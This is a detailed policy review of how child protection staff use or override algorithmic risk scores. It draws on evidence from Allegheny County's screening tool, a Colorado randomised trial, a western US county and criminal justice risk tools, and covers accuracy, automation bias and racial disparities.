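Recent events affected the weaker judges more. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they became much more likely to detain other people with low scores. Misconduct rates did not detectably improve as a result. Child protection workers could react in the same way after a child's death, by raising the risk levels of families who merely resemble the one in the news.

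Public pressure can also make decision-makers follow a tool more closely without making them more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct rates changed little, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice.

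The judges' use of substance abuse as a reason to override seems to contradict the federal probation results, where it was the most common reason for discretionary overrides that made the levels less accurate. This may be because the federal tool already counted substance abuse and the bail algorithm did not. The same fact can therefore be a good reason to override one tool but not another, so a list of approved reasons copied from an agency with a different tool could encourage overrides that reduce accuracy.

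The evidence on what made some judges better is only suggestive. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, so the researchers separated out the judges who probably did worse than the algorithm and compared them with the rest. Some judges in the better group may not have beaten the algorithm. An agency with 20 caseworkers would have even more trouble telling skill from luck.

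### How far this applies to child protection

The closest parallel to California's discretionary override is a federal officer's decision to raise someone from low to low/moderate. Officers did this for about 5,100 people, and about 8 percent of those they raised were arrested again. The rate was 7 percent among matched people who stayed at low and 17 percent among people the tool itself had scored as low/moderate. If child protection workers choose the same way, most of the families they raise by one level will have been scored correctly to begin with.

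The fall in AUC from 0.67 to 0.63 is harder to apply to child protection in California. Federal officers could raise a person by several levels, and they moved 13.5 percent of the low-scoring people who received discretionary overrides straight to the high level. California allows a change of only one level, so the AUC among overridden families would not fall even if workers were no better than the federal officers at choosing whom to override.

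Child protection workers may have better information than the bail judges did. The judges generally made their decision from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. A child protection investigator has visited the home and talked to the family. The investigator can still misjudge what they learned, but has a better chance of finding a decisive fact that the score left out.

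This advantage should grow with time, but the criminal justice evidence provides little test of that. The federal study and both Quebec studies used first assessments, when staff often knew the person only slightly. They therefore support caution about overrides at a family's first assessment, but they do not test California's rule that a worker may lower the level at a reassessment, after months of contact. Staff also lowered the level in only about 1 percent of the federal overrides and 2 percent of the Quebec youth assessments, so the studies provide little evidence about downward overrides.

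The two fields also differ in how much the agency influences the outcome being measured. A probation officer does not usually make the arrest that counts as reoffending, but a child protection agency helps produce the reports and removals that count as recurrence. Child protection overrides could therefore look more accurate than probation overrides even if the workers were no more skilled.

Removal is also rarer than arrest. In the federal sample, 19 percent of people had a new arrest within two years. Suppose that only 2 percent of low-scoring families have a child removed, and workers raise the risk level of families who are twice as likely to have a removal. The workers have found useful information, yet 96 of every 100 families they raise will have no removal. An agency that judged each override by its outcome would conclude that its workers were nearly always wrong.

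Finally, many of the worst results in criminal justice come from raising people's risk level because of the type of offence. In child protection, the SDM forms use policy overrides, which are not meant as forecasts, for the most serious injuries and sexual abuse. If workers leave those cases to the policy, seriousness should distort their discretionary overrides less than it does on average in criminal justice. But in the federal system, 36 percent of discretionary overrides involved reasons that belonged under a policy override, which suggests that child protection workers may not keep the two separate either.

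Double-counting could be a bigger problem with a predictive risk model than with a form. Before citing a mother's drug use as a reason to raise the level, a probation officer or SDM investigator can check whether the form already counts it. A screener using a model built from hundreds of variables usually can't tell which ones affected a particular score. The details of a new call are a safer reason to disagree with the score, because the AFST does not use them.

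## Allegheny County: what happened when screeners departed from the score

Staff in Allegheny County have departed from their tool far more often than the California workers in Johnson's study, who overrode 1.5 percent of risk levels. In the AFST's first years, they screened out between a quarter and a third of the reports that the tool had marked for investigation. The county has shared its hotline records with several research teams, including records from a period when the tool displayed wrong scores because of a technical fault. The resulting studies compare decisions made by staff who had the score with decisions made in the same office before the score existed, and with the decisions that would have resulted from using the score alone. Unlike the probation studies, they do not follow the overridden reports as a group.

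### The rule

The AFST affects only reports that Pennsylvania law allows the county to close without an investigation, most of which allege neglect. Reports of abuse, as state law defines it, always go to an investigator. In 2017, staff could close 11,751 of the 15,768 reports the hotline received, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

Each report gets one score from 1 to 20, the highest of any child on it. The latest detailed rules come from the 2024 summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services:

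- **High-risk protocol:** if the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16, the software selects "screen in".
- **Low-risk protocol:** if the score is 1 to 12 and every child is 7 or older, the software selects "screen out".
- **No protocol:** for all other reports, the screener sees the score and the software selects nothing.

Supervisors may override both defaults, but screening out a high-risk report is harder than screening in a low-risk one. Only the former needs a supervisor's approval, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The supervisor must also justify that decision in writing, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019). Like California's one-way rule, this favours more intervention, but it restricts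 the screening decision rather than changes to the risk level.

The county has changed the conditions several times.

| Period | Default to screen in | Default to screen out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal score of 18 or more | None |
| November 2018 to October 2019 | Score of 18 or more and a child aged 16 or younger | Score below 11 and all children 12 or older |
| Rules published in 2024 | Score of 18 or more and a child under 16 | Score of 12 or less and all children 7 or older |

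The October 2019 change made the low-risk protocol much broader. Under the earlier conditions, it covered only 4 percent of reports, while the high-risk protocol covered 24 percent and the remaining 72 percent had no default. Each score was meant to cover 5 percent of children's records, so scores of 18 to 20 should cover about 15 percent. The high-risk protocol's share of reports is higher mainly because one high-scoring child determines the score for the whole report.

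The county's wording of the high-risk conditions doesn't require the child under 16 to be the one with the high score. If a 17-year-old with a long history scores high, a younger sibling with a low score could fall under the protocol. A supervisor who notices this may have a good reason to override, depending on what the caller alleged and about whom.

When a protocol applies, the screen shows the protocol's name instead of the score. Staff cannot tell an 18, just over the cutoff, from a 20, which places a child in the top 5 percent. If the county wants supervisors to override mainly in borderline cases, it should show them the score.

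Most departures from the score in Allegheny are not overrides, because they do not replace a default decision. For example, a screener might close a report that scored 17, or refer one that scored 3 for investigation when a toddler lives in the home. An audit limited to overrides would miss these decisions.

The second version of the model, introduced in late 2018, also uses the type of allegation, though not the details of the call. A supervisor who overrides the score because "this is only a truancy report" may therefore be adjusting for something the score already includes.

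### "Mandatory" reports that staff screened out

Until late 2018, the software labelled the highest-scoring reports "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor could approve closing them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened in only 66 percent of the reports that displayed this label between August 2016 and December 2017. An earlier analysis by Chouldechova and others, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites, found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins.

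Both figures are much higher than the 10.6 percent of risk levels that US federal probation officers changed. They are close to the 32.5 percent that youth workers in Quebec changed, but those workers almost always raised the level, whereas every override of a mandatory screen-in meant doing less than the tool recommended.

The tool still changed many decisions. Before the county introduced it, staff screened in 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified for the label. Afterwards they screened in 71 percent of qualifying reports, including some that did not display the label because of the technical fault. The overall share of reports screened in stayed at about 45 percent, so staff investigated more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones.

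In its 2019 *Frequently-Asked Questions*, the county addressed whether caseworkers would be afraid to "defy the score". It said that it never intended the algorithm to replace human decisions and that workers can report scores that seem wrong or surprising. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, also describes the tool as supporting professional judgment. But it describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the model predicts court-ordered removal. A supervisor who takes that description literally may find it harder to justify closing a high-scoring report.

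General reassurance that staff may use their judgment gives a supervisor little help with a particular report. Some screeners told interviewers that they felt pressure to follow the score. Screeners rarely learn what happened to a family after their recommendation, so they cannot easily tell which departures from the score were wise. In 2024 the county planned a training module for new staff and individual feedback on when overrides improve or weaken decisions. That feedback would be more useful than a reminder to use judgment, if the county bases it on outcomes rather than on how often staff agree with the tool.

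The county wrote in 2024 that supervisors override the defaults "regularly", but it did not publish a rate. The early figures may not reflect the rate in 2024, because the county had since replaced the model, dropped the word "mandatory", added the condition about a child's age and introduced a default to screen out. Any of these changes could have changed how often supervisors override.

### What screeners did when the score was wrong

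During the tool's first year and a half, some database queries wrongly returned zero for facts the model used, including parts of a family's history with child protection. A family with a long record could get a score that did not reflect it. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the displayed scores, most of which were right or nearly right.

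When the displayed score was too low, screeners often acted as though they had seen a higher one. Among reports displaying a score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. Investigators, who never see the score, then accepted for services more than half of the families with understated scores, but only 15 percent of the other families in that range. The extra investigations therefore seem to have been worthwhile by the agency's standard.

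Screeners may not have recognized that the scores were wrong. They could still read the family's records, in which the missing history appeared correctly. A screener who decided from the records and the call, and hardly looked at the score, would have produced the same results. The study is good evidence that screeners did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that people can detect errors in a score they are relying on.

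The evidence about scores that were too high is less reassuring. Staff screened in 57 percent of the reports that displayed the "mandatory" label by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all the reports that displayed it. This difference is the basis for the paper's conclusion that staff were more willing to override the label when it was wrong, even though an override required a supervisor's approval.

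But in a 2022 reanalysis of the same period, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted only 41 reports that displayed the label by mistake. If the 57 percent is based on about that many reports, its margin of error is around 15 percentage points, and the difference from 66 percent could easily be due to chance.

The reanalysis also accounted for the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener. Reports that wrongly displayed the label were more likely to be screened in than similar reports without it, and the resulting investigations were less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Still, both would be expected if the label had led staff to open unnecessary investigations, an example of automation bias.

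The reanalysis supported the earlier result about scores that were too low. Reports with these scores had about 70 percent higher odds of being screened in than error-free reports with the same correct score, and the families were much more likely to receive services. This suggests that the fault mostly affected families at even higher risk than their correct scores indicated, and that screeners noticed something about them.

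The county's experience is evidence that staff can identify families whom a faulty score would miss, but it offers little evidence that they will override a faulty score when the system has labelled the report high risk. An agency that relies on supervisors to catch both kinds of error should test separately whether they catch wrongly high scores, for example by checking the data behind a random sample of high-risk defaults.

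Working conditions probably helped screeners catch errors. A typical report took 30 to 60 minutes to process, whereas Polish job counsellors had about five minutes for an interview. Many Allegheny screeners had also learned to read the records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would correct errors equally well. New staff may never have had to form a view without a score, so the county could lose this safeguard as experienced screeners leave, even if its rules stay the same.

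### Racial disparity with and without discretion

Over half of the reports that Allegheny County receives involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of its population is Black. Whether screeners' discretion makes this disparity better or worse depends on what it is compared with. The 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues compares screeners' decisions with the county's earlier decisions and with a hypothetical policy of screening in the highest-scoring reports until the number of investigations matched the real one.

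| Who decided | Screened in, reports with a Black child | Screened in, other reports | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Score alone | 66% | 51% | 15 |

Racial and poverty gaps in screen-in rates were smaller when staff made decisions using the score than they would have been with the score alone. Staff screened in 58 percent of children in high-poverty neighbourhoods and 57 percent of others, whereas using the score alone would have resulted in rates of 65 and 54 percent.

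The researchers found no sign that screeners followed the score more closely for one racial group than for another. The gap narrowed because screeners used other information, which they did for everyone. This matters for an override rule because in some courts judges have departed from recommendations more often for defendants of one race, which widened disparities.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and others, 2022) reached a similar conclusion. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that its comparison is purely theoretical, because the county did not design the AFST to operate without people. The same objection applies to the last row of the table, because no one had proposed closing and investigating reports by score alone.

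The comparison is still useful to an agency deciding how hard a default should be to override. Making overrides harder moves decisions closer to the score, which could widen the racial gap in Allegheny. How much it would widen depends on which reports the default covers. The county's high-risk protocol covered about a quarter of reports in 2019, so even a complete ban on overriding it would have been far from a score-only policy.

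Staff could narrow the gap in screening rates without making better decisions, either by closing reports about Black children who needed help or by investigating White families who did not need it. To tell whether a smaller gap reflects better decisions, a researcher needs to know which children were at risk.

Screeners and the score are harder to compare on accuracy than on disparity. Whether a child is later removed from home is a poor test, because the developers trained the model to predict removal, while screeners must also consider immediate safety and whether an investigation would help.

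The score itself was less accurate for Black children. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported that the second version had an AUC of 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children. They also checked the scores against hospital records. Among non-Black children, the odds of a later injury visit were 1.9 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports, compared with 1.4 times as high among Black children. A high-risk label was therefore somewhat less informative about a Black child's risk of injury.

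### Did the tool narrow the gap?

According to the reanalysis, the gap was 9 percentage points both before and after the county introduced the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool narrowed it. They studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to September 2019 and compared the change for Black children with the change for White children. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report if it involved a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or nearly a third. After they accounted for the score and the facts of the report, the gap was 6.4 points, and the tool reduced it by about half.

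The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. The reanalysis stopped at the end of 2017 and used different exclusions, and its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a reduction of about 3 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues had many more years of records, but their method assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. The gap across all reports fell sharply in 2016 and then partly returned, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted.

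That difference suggests the default was responsible. For reports with scores of 18 to 20, the racial gap fell by 6 percentage points, or about two thirds. Before the tool, staff had closed high-scoring reports about White children more readily than those about Black children. Once closing these reports required a supervisor's approval, staff did so less often, and the closure rates for the two groups moved closer together. Among 29 screeners who had handled enough reports both before and after, racial gaps also varied much less from one screener to another once the tool was in use.

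Together with the score-only comparison, this suggests that staff using the score produced less disparity than either staff alone or the score alone. The comparison is approximate because the studies cover different years, but it is a reason to doubt claims that attribute bias solely to staff discretion or solely to the algorithm.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who wrote the 2026 article with one coauthor, helped build the AFST. They still work with the county and have interests in a consulting company, all of which they disclose. They and their coauthor found that the tool cut the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 percentage points, about half, but the estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. The result deserves a check by a team with no stake in the tool, especially given this uncertainty.

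### Did decisions become more accurate?

Before the county had a tool, staff screened out one in four reports about the children whom the model would have ranked as highest risk. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that nine in ten of these screened-out children had another report within two years, and that half of the highest-risk children who were screened in went into foster care. Staff also investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1 percent of those investigations led to a placement. Better use of the records could have improved some decisions.

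Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of error. They counted a missed case when staff screened out a report and a child was removed from home within the next six months. They counted an unneeded investigation when staff screened in a report and no removal followed or, in an alternative version, when no allegation was substantiated.

| Per 1,000 neglect reports | White children, before | White children, after | Black children, before | Black children, after |
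|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Screened out, then a removal | 15 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Screened in, no removal | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Screened in, nothing substantiated | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Every figure fell, but a general decline in removals could explain part of the fall in missed cases. The article's figures for abuse reports allow a rough check, since the county investigates all of these reports whatever their score. The share followed by a removal within six months fell by about a quarter for White children, from 5.8 to 4.3 percent, and by about a fifth for Black children, from 10.7 to 8.6 percent. These relative declines are at least as large as those in missed neglect cases.

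The pattern by score is better evidence that the tool had an effect, because missed cases fell among high-scoring reports but hardly changed among the others. A general decline in removals would not readily explain that difference. The fall in unneeded investigations is also more convincing in light of the abuse reports, since fewer removals would normally increase them.

Under the high-risk default, staff missed fewer removals among reports with scores of 18 to 20 but carried out more investigations that were not followed by a removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that such investigations may still help a family, and they found fewer investigations without a substantiated allegation at every level of risk. Their figures do not measure how families experienced the extra investigations.

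Two evaluations by Stanford University researchers used other measures. The county commissioned both after deciding, for practical reasons, not to run a randomised trial. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a screen-out as accurate if no new report arrived within two months. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that the tool did not increase the rate of investigations but appeared to change which children staff investigated. Rittenhouse and colleagues read the evaluation as suggesting that screen-in decisions became more accurate, particularly for White children, though it had limited power to detect effects.

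The later evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), tested the second version of the model. It compared about 20,000 children reported from late October 2019 with about 31,000 reported before any tool existed. It adjusted for the children's characteristics and for the pandemic, and used abuse reports as a second comparison.

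| Outcome | Change for neglect reports | Change for abuse reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services after an investigation | Down 8 points (20%) | Down 3.8 points (18%) |
| Removal within 180 days of an investigation | Down 2.7 points (33%) | Down 1.5 points (33%) |

Both outcomes changed by almost the same percentage whether or not the score could affect the decision, so the fall in removals is poor evidence that the tool prevented any. Something else, such as a change in agency policy, probably reduced both.

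The results for closed reports are more favourable. The chance that a screened-out neglect report was followed by a new report within 180 days fell by 1.4 percentage points, and the chance that it was followed by a new report that led to services fell by 2.7 points, or about 40 percent. Staff seem to have been closing safer cases. But the tool also influenced which new reports led to services. A family with a low score the first time will often have a low score the next time, so staff may close the second report for the same reason. Counting all new reports avoids this problem, but the fall in that measure was much smaller.

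The studies conflict most clearly over services. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a larger share of investigations led to services after the first version of the tool was introduced. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the share was lower under the second version than before any tool was in use. Both could be right, since the agency may have changed its standard for opening cases in the meantime. If so, acceptance for services is a poor measure for comparing periods years apart, although it works better for comparing reports from the same period, as in the study of wrong scores.

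Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that the tool and the accompanying policy changes modestly improved accuracy without making children less safe. They could not separate the tool's effects from those of the policy changes, and they caution that nobody can know what would have happened without the pandemic. The other before-and-after studies also found modest improvement overall. None of these studies tests whether supervisors were right to override.

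### Families near the cutoff

A newer study, *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025), examines what happens to children when a default leads to an investigation. It compares children just above the cutoff for the default with children just below it. The 2026 article describes it as a study of the high-risk protocol's cutoff. Children close to either side of the cutoff should be much alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the default.

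In the two months after the report, children just above the cutoff had fewer injuries and more preventive health care. The researchers attribute this to the investigation rather than to removal from home. Investigations also made a parent more likely to go to jail, which may protect some children and harm others.

This is stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparisons, because all the children were in the same system at the same time, and because injuries depend less on the agency's decisions than removals do. If the result holds, it weakens the case for supervisors routinely overriding the default when a score is barely high enough to trigger it.

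The study supports having a default more than it supports banning overrides. The measured benefit comes only from families for whom the default changed what staff did. When a supervisor screens out a family just above the cutoff, as staff would have done just below it, the default has made no difference, so that family adds nothing to the benefit. The study therefore does not show that overrides are mistakes, and supervisors may be choosing exactly the families whom an investigation would not help.

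### What one county's records can support

Few agencies could repeat these studies. Allegheny County links child protection records with jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records, and researchers could check scores against records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. The county had no assessment tool before the AFST, so an agency that replaces an SDM form with a predictive model would probably see a different change from Allegheny's, because its staff already have a structured assessment.

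Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that their results may not hold elsewhere. They think much of the reduction in disparity came from the default, so a county that displays a similar score without a default may not see the same reduction. Results could also differ where supervisors approve nearly all override requests or nearly none.

Researchers could use Allegheny's records to answer the question the studies leave open. If the high-risk protocol still covers about a quarter of the county's roughly 11,750 neglect reports a year, and supervisors still override a quarter of those defaults, the county has about 700 overrides a year, compared with 114 in Johnson's entire California study.

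The county could compare screened-out families who scored 18 to 20, where a supervisor overrode the default, with screened-out families who scored 13 to 17, where there was no default. Neither group was investigated after that report, so services that follow an investigation could not distort the comparison. If later injuries and removals were no more common in the overridden group, supervisors would have been picking out high-scoring families whose risk was lower than the score indicated. If they were much more common, the county would have reason to restrict overrides or examine the written justifications closely. Splitting the results by supervisor and by the reason for the override would then show which overrides to discourage.

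## Trials and recent studies of workers who were free to ignore the score

It is hard to tell how much of the tool's effect in Allegheny came from the score and how much from the default. Two recent studies come from counties that showed staff a similar score without a default. In one, a randomised trial in Colorado, children came to less harm when staff could see the score, even though staff did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

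### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills ran their trial from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers reviewed the reports that had come in since their last meeting. For each report, a team read out the allegation, looked up the family's records and talked until everyone agreed on whether to investigate. Teams screened in about 30 percent of reports, compared with a national average of about half.

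The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned families to have their scores shown or hidden, and families were meant to stay in the same group if reported again. Teams looked up every report in the tool, but for families in the comparison group the screen showed no score, and the note-taker wrote "No Score".

Like the AFST, the model predicted removal from home within two years and gave a score from 1 to 20. It relied mostly on records of the household's past involvement with child protection and used no information about the current allegation. The screen showed each child's score, with the highest one most prominent. It also showed the chance of removal at each score, which was under 0.5 percent at 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. It did not show why a child had a particular score.

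Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but did not require it, and staff faced no consequences for leaving it out. Training included examples of cases that the score should not decide. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history. Teams should not investigate a new allegation that does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history. Teams usually did look at the score, and wrote it down in 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

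### Effects on the children

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure harm. They counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment and combined them into a harm index that gives each kind equal weight. They started counting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself lead to a medical visit.

| Outcome | Score hidden | Score shown | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
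| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| *Visits per 100 children* | | | |
| High-priority | 54 | 47 | 0.11 |
| Injury | 17 | 13 | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency | 14 | 12 | 0.34 |
| Substance exposure | 8 | 4.5 | 0.06 |
| Intentional injury | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.59 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if showing the score had no effect. All six kinds of visit became less frequent, but none of the six changes is statistically significant on its own at the usual 5 percent level, and the change in the combined index is only just significant. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them. A simple count of harm-related visits gives a weaker result, a 13 percent fall with a p-value of 0.10.

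Children whom the agency removed during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children, so the average effect was about a ninth of that gap. Much of the effect came from the worst cases. The share of children in the most severe 1 percent of the index fell from 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent. This drop is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), although Grimon and Mills did not register this test in advance either.

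The agency's records would not have shown most of this. Repeat reports fell by about 5 percent, which could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

The evidence on racial disparity is much more limited because only 170 of the children were Black. When the score was hidden, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to screen in low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. When it was shown, the gap almost disappeared, but some groups in this comparison contained as few as 23 children. The reduction was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Grimon and Mills added race data from hospital records or used the full 1 to 20 scale, as planned. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by more than half, but none of those changes was significant. An earlier draft reported that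 they were jointly significant because of a software error.

### How a score can help without being followed

Teams screened in about 30 percent of children whether or not they saw the score. They screened in high-scoring and low-scoring children at nearly the same rate, and showing the score hardly changed that. An earlier draft reported that teams became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children once they saw the score. Grimon and Mills have withdrawn that result, which came from including 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool.

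Grimon and Mills argue that the score reduced harm by changing which families teams chose from among those with similar scores. It did not do so by sending investigators to more high-scoring families. Suppose 100 families score 20, ten of them have a child in serious danger, and a team investigates 30 of the 100. Those 30 might include three of the ten dangerous cases without the score and seven with it. The team investigates 30 percent of the families either way, so any measure of agreement with the score would be unchanged, but with the score the team misses three dangerous cases instead of seven.

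The trial data fit this account at the top of the scale. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score and 0.1 above when they could. The difference is large but based on few children (p = 0.07).

Grimon and Mills also tested whether seeing the score helped teams choose which families to screen out, across all scores. Random assignment gave the two groups of children about the same starting risk, and teams screened out the same share of each. If the screened-out children in one group later came to less harm, the teams must have been better at recognising who was safe in that group. The harm index for screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had seen the score, but this difference is significant only at the 10 percent level.

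Investigators found an injury in about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 percent when it had not. Among children scoring 16 to 20, those investigated by teams without the score tended to have had fewer recent harm-related hospital visits than those the teams screened out. This difference disappeared when teams had the score, although they could not see medical records in either case.

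The score summarized a family's history, yet it helped teams choose between families with similar histories, probably because it left them more attention for everything else. When the score was visible, teams mentioned siblings or custody in their notes 4.1 percentage points more often, and used words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", 4.3 points more often. These are small changes in a rough measure. The benefit was also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams recorded uncertainty in their notes or discussed the case for at least 15 minutes. In other cases, showing the score made almost no difference to harm.

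Teams also had good reasons not to investigate every high-scoring family. Many already had an open case, and 30 percent of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year. Another visit might add little for them, however high their risk.

### Other explanations

Some other explanations are easy to set aside. The same teams handled both groups of families on the same mornings, so any extra effort workers made because researchers were watching should have affected both groups. Investigators did not have access to the tool, so they could not have been reacting to high scores, and their behaviour could not explain why screened-out children were safer. The overall number of hospital visits barely changed, which suggests that families had not become less willing to go.

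It is harder to know whether the number itself mattered. Seeing any score may only have reminded teams to consider the family's history. Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out, although teams in the comparison group also opened the tool and recorded that it gave no score. If a reminder was enough, an agency could get some of the benefit from a checklist.

The randomisation also had faults. A software error overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills excluded. A later correction made large sibling groups without a listed mother more likely to have their scores shown, and moved 80 children from the comparison group to the group with visible scores partway through the trial. The researchers adjusted for family size, and the two groups looked alike on recorded characteristics. Under an extreme assumption about the 80 children, the effect on the harm index shrinks only slightly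 but is no longer significant at the 10 percent level.

The explanation also requires the investigations to have been very effective. Screened-out children made up 70 percent of the sample, and their harm fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which accounts for about 0.04 of the overall fall of 0.05. If teams had merely exchanged safer children for more endangered ones, total harm among the investigated children should have risen by as much. It did not, so if the explanation is right, the investigations must have prevented nearly all of the additional harm. That is possible, especially if a few very endangered children account for most of that harm, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

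As further support, Grimon and Mills note that harm fell most in groups where the choice of which families to investigate improved most. This adds little, because they measure that improvement by harm among screened-out children. These children make up most of every group, so a chance fall in harm among them would look like better choices and also lower the group's average.

### Would a stricter rule have done better?

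The trial had no group in which decisions depended only on the score, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others whatever the score. Grimon and Mills simulated such a group by assuming that the agency would investigate the 30 percent of children with the highest scores.

Where the workers and the score agreed, the simulation used the child's actual outcome. Where workers had investigated a child whom the score would have screened out, it assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the score. Where the score would have added an investigation, it used a range of values for how much harm that investigation might prevent. Even with the assumption that favoured the score, teams with the score did better than the score alone, unless an investigation prevented an implausibly large amount of harm. The simulation therefore gives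 no reason to hand decisions to the score, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it does not prove that the workers were better.

A second exercise, closer to a real override rule, estimates what an agency would gain by making investigation mandatory above a high score, as Allegheny's early "mandatory" label was meant to do. The gain depends on whether staff already see the score. When the score was hidden, the children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out went on to suffer a lot of harm, so a mandate might have protected some of them. When it was shown, the children they screened out suffered close to the average amount of harm, so a mandate would have brought many more investigations for a small gain.

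This result is hard to reconcile with the Allegheny study of families near the cutoff, in which children just above the threshold for the default had fewer injuries. The results could differ because Allegheny's screeners do not decide in teams of five and the families near its cutoff score around 18, not 20. An agency should not assume that either result will hold for its own staff.

Under the simulated score-only policy, more Hispanic and low-income children would also have been investigated than under workers' own decisions. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the additional investigations would have reduced harm more in those groups.

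### A county where the effect faded

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a very similar model in a large county in the western United States, which introduced it in December 2021. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool, so this is partly a developer's evaluation. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to discuss up to four reports. The supervisor could see a score from 1 to 20, a colour from green to red and a category from "very low" to "very high". The county attached no recommended action to any category, and told supervisors to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise run meetings as before.

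The score was available only in morning sessions. The abstract describes a before-and-after comparison with the afternoon sessions, but according to the paper's discussion of its limitations, unreliable timestamps made this impossible. Comparing the two sessions directly would be misleading, because teams screened in 48 percent of reports in the morning and 37 percent in the afternoon, although the average score was the same.

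Haim and Vaithianathan give two sets of estimates, one for reports where the team used the score and another for reports where it was available. The changes in screening rates below are calculated from their regression results.

| Risk category | Team used the score | Score was available |
|---|---:|---:|
| Very low | −2 points | −4 points |
| Low | −9 | −4 |
| Medium | −9 | −2 |
| High | −4 | +5 |
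| Very high | −2 | +2 |

In both columns, teams appear to have investigated fewer low-scoring families. The columns differ for high-scoring families, and several of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The first column is less reliable because teams chose when to consult the score and may have done so in unusual cases.

The results for families are no clearer. One analysis links use of the score to fewer repeat reports within two years, but a table of averages shows more (56 percent versus 51 percent). The paper also concludes that the score moved low-risk families from formal investigations to a less intrusive assessment, but the estimates based on the score's availability show fewer of those assessments and no clear change in formal investigations.

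The effects were concentrated in the early months, even though recorded use of the score rose over time. Staff may have learned what they could from the score, or they may have kept opening it out of habit while paying it less attention. The model may also have become less accurate. An agency that monitors only how often staff open the tool would not notice any of these changes. Something similar could have happened in Colorado, where children who entered the trial in its last quarter showed no benefit, although Grimon and Mills had little time to follow them.

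Colours may have acted as an unofficial recommendation. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just below and just above each boundary between categories. Most boundaries made no difference, but crossing from orange to red made teams more likely to investigate and to choose a formal investigation. At the boundary between "very low" and "low", the screening rate unexpectedly fell. Because the study tested four boundaries and more than one outcome, some of these results could be due to chance. An agency that wants no default should still check whether its screen design has created one.

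Because the effects were modest and temporary, Haim and Vaithianathan suggest a stronger rule. Teams would have to investigate every report in the "high" and "very high" categories unless they gave reasons for overriding the presumption. The researchers argue that the score predicted removal better than the teams' decisions did. As in Allegheny, that comparison gives the model an advantage, and the teams were applying a legal test to a current allegation.

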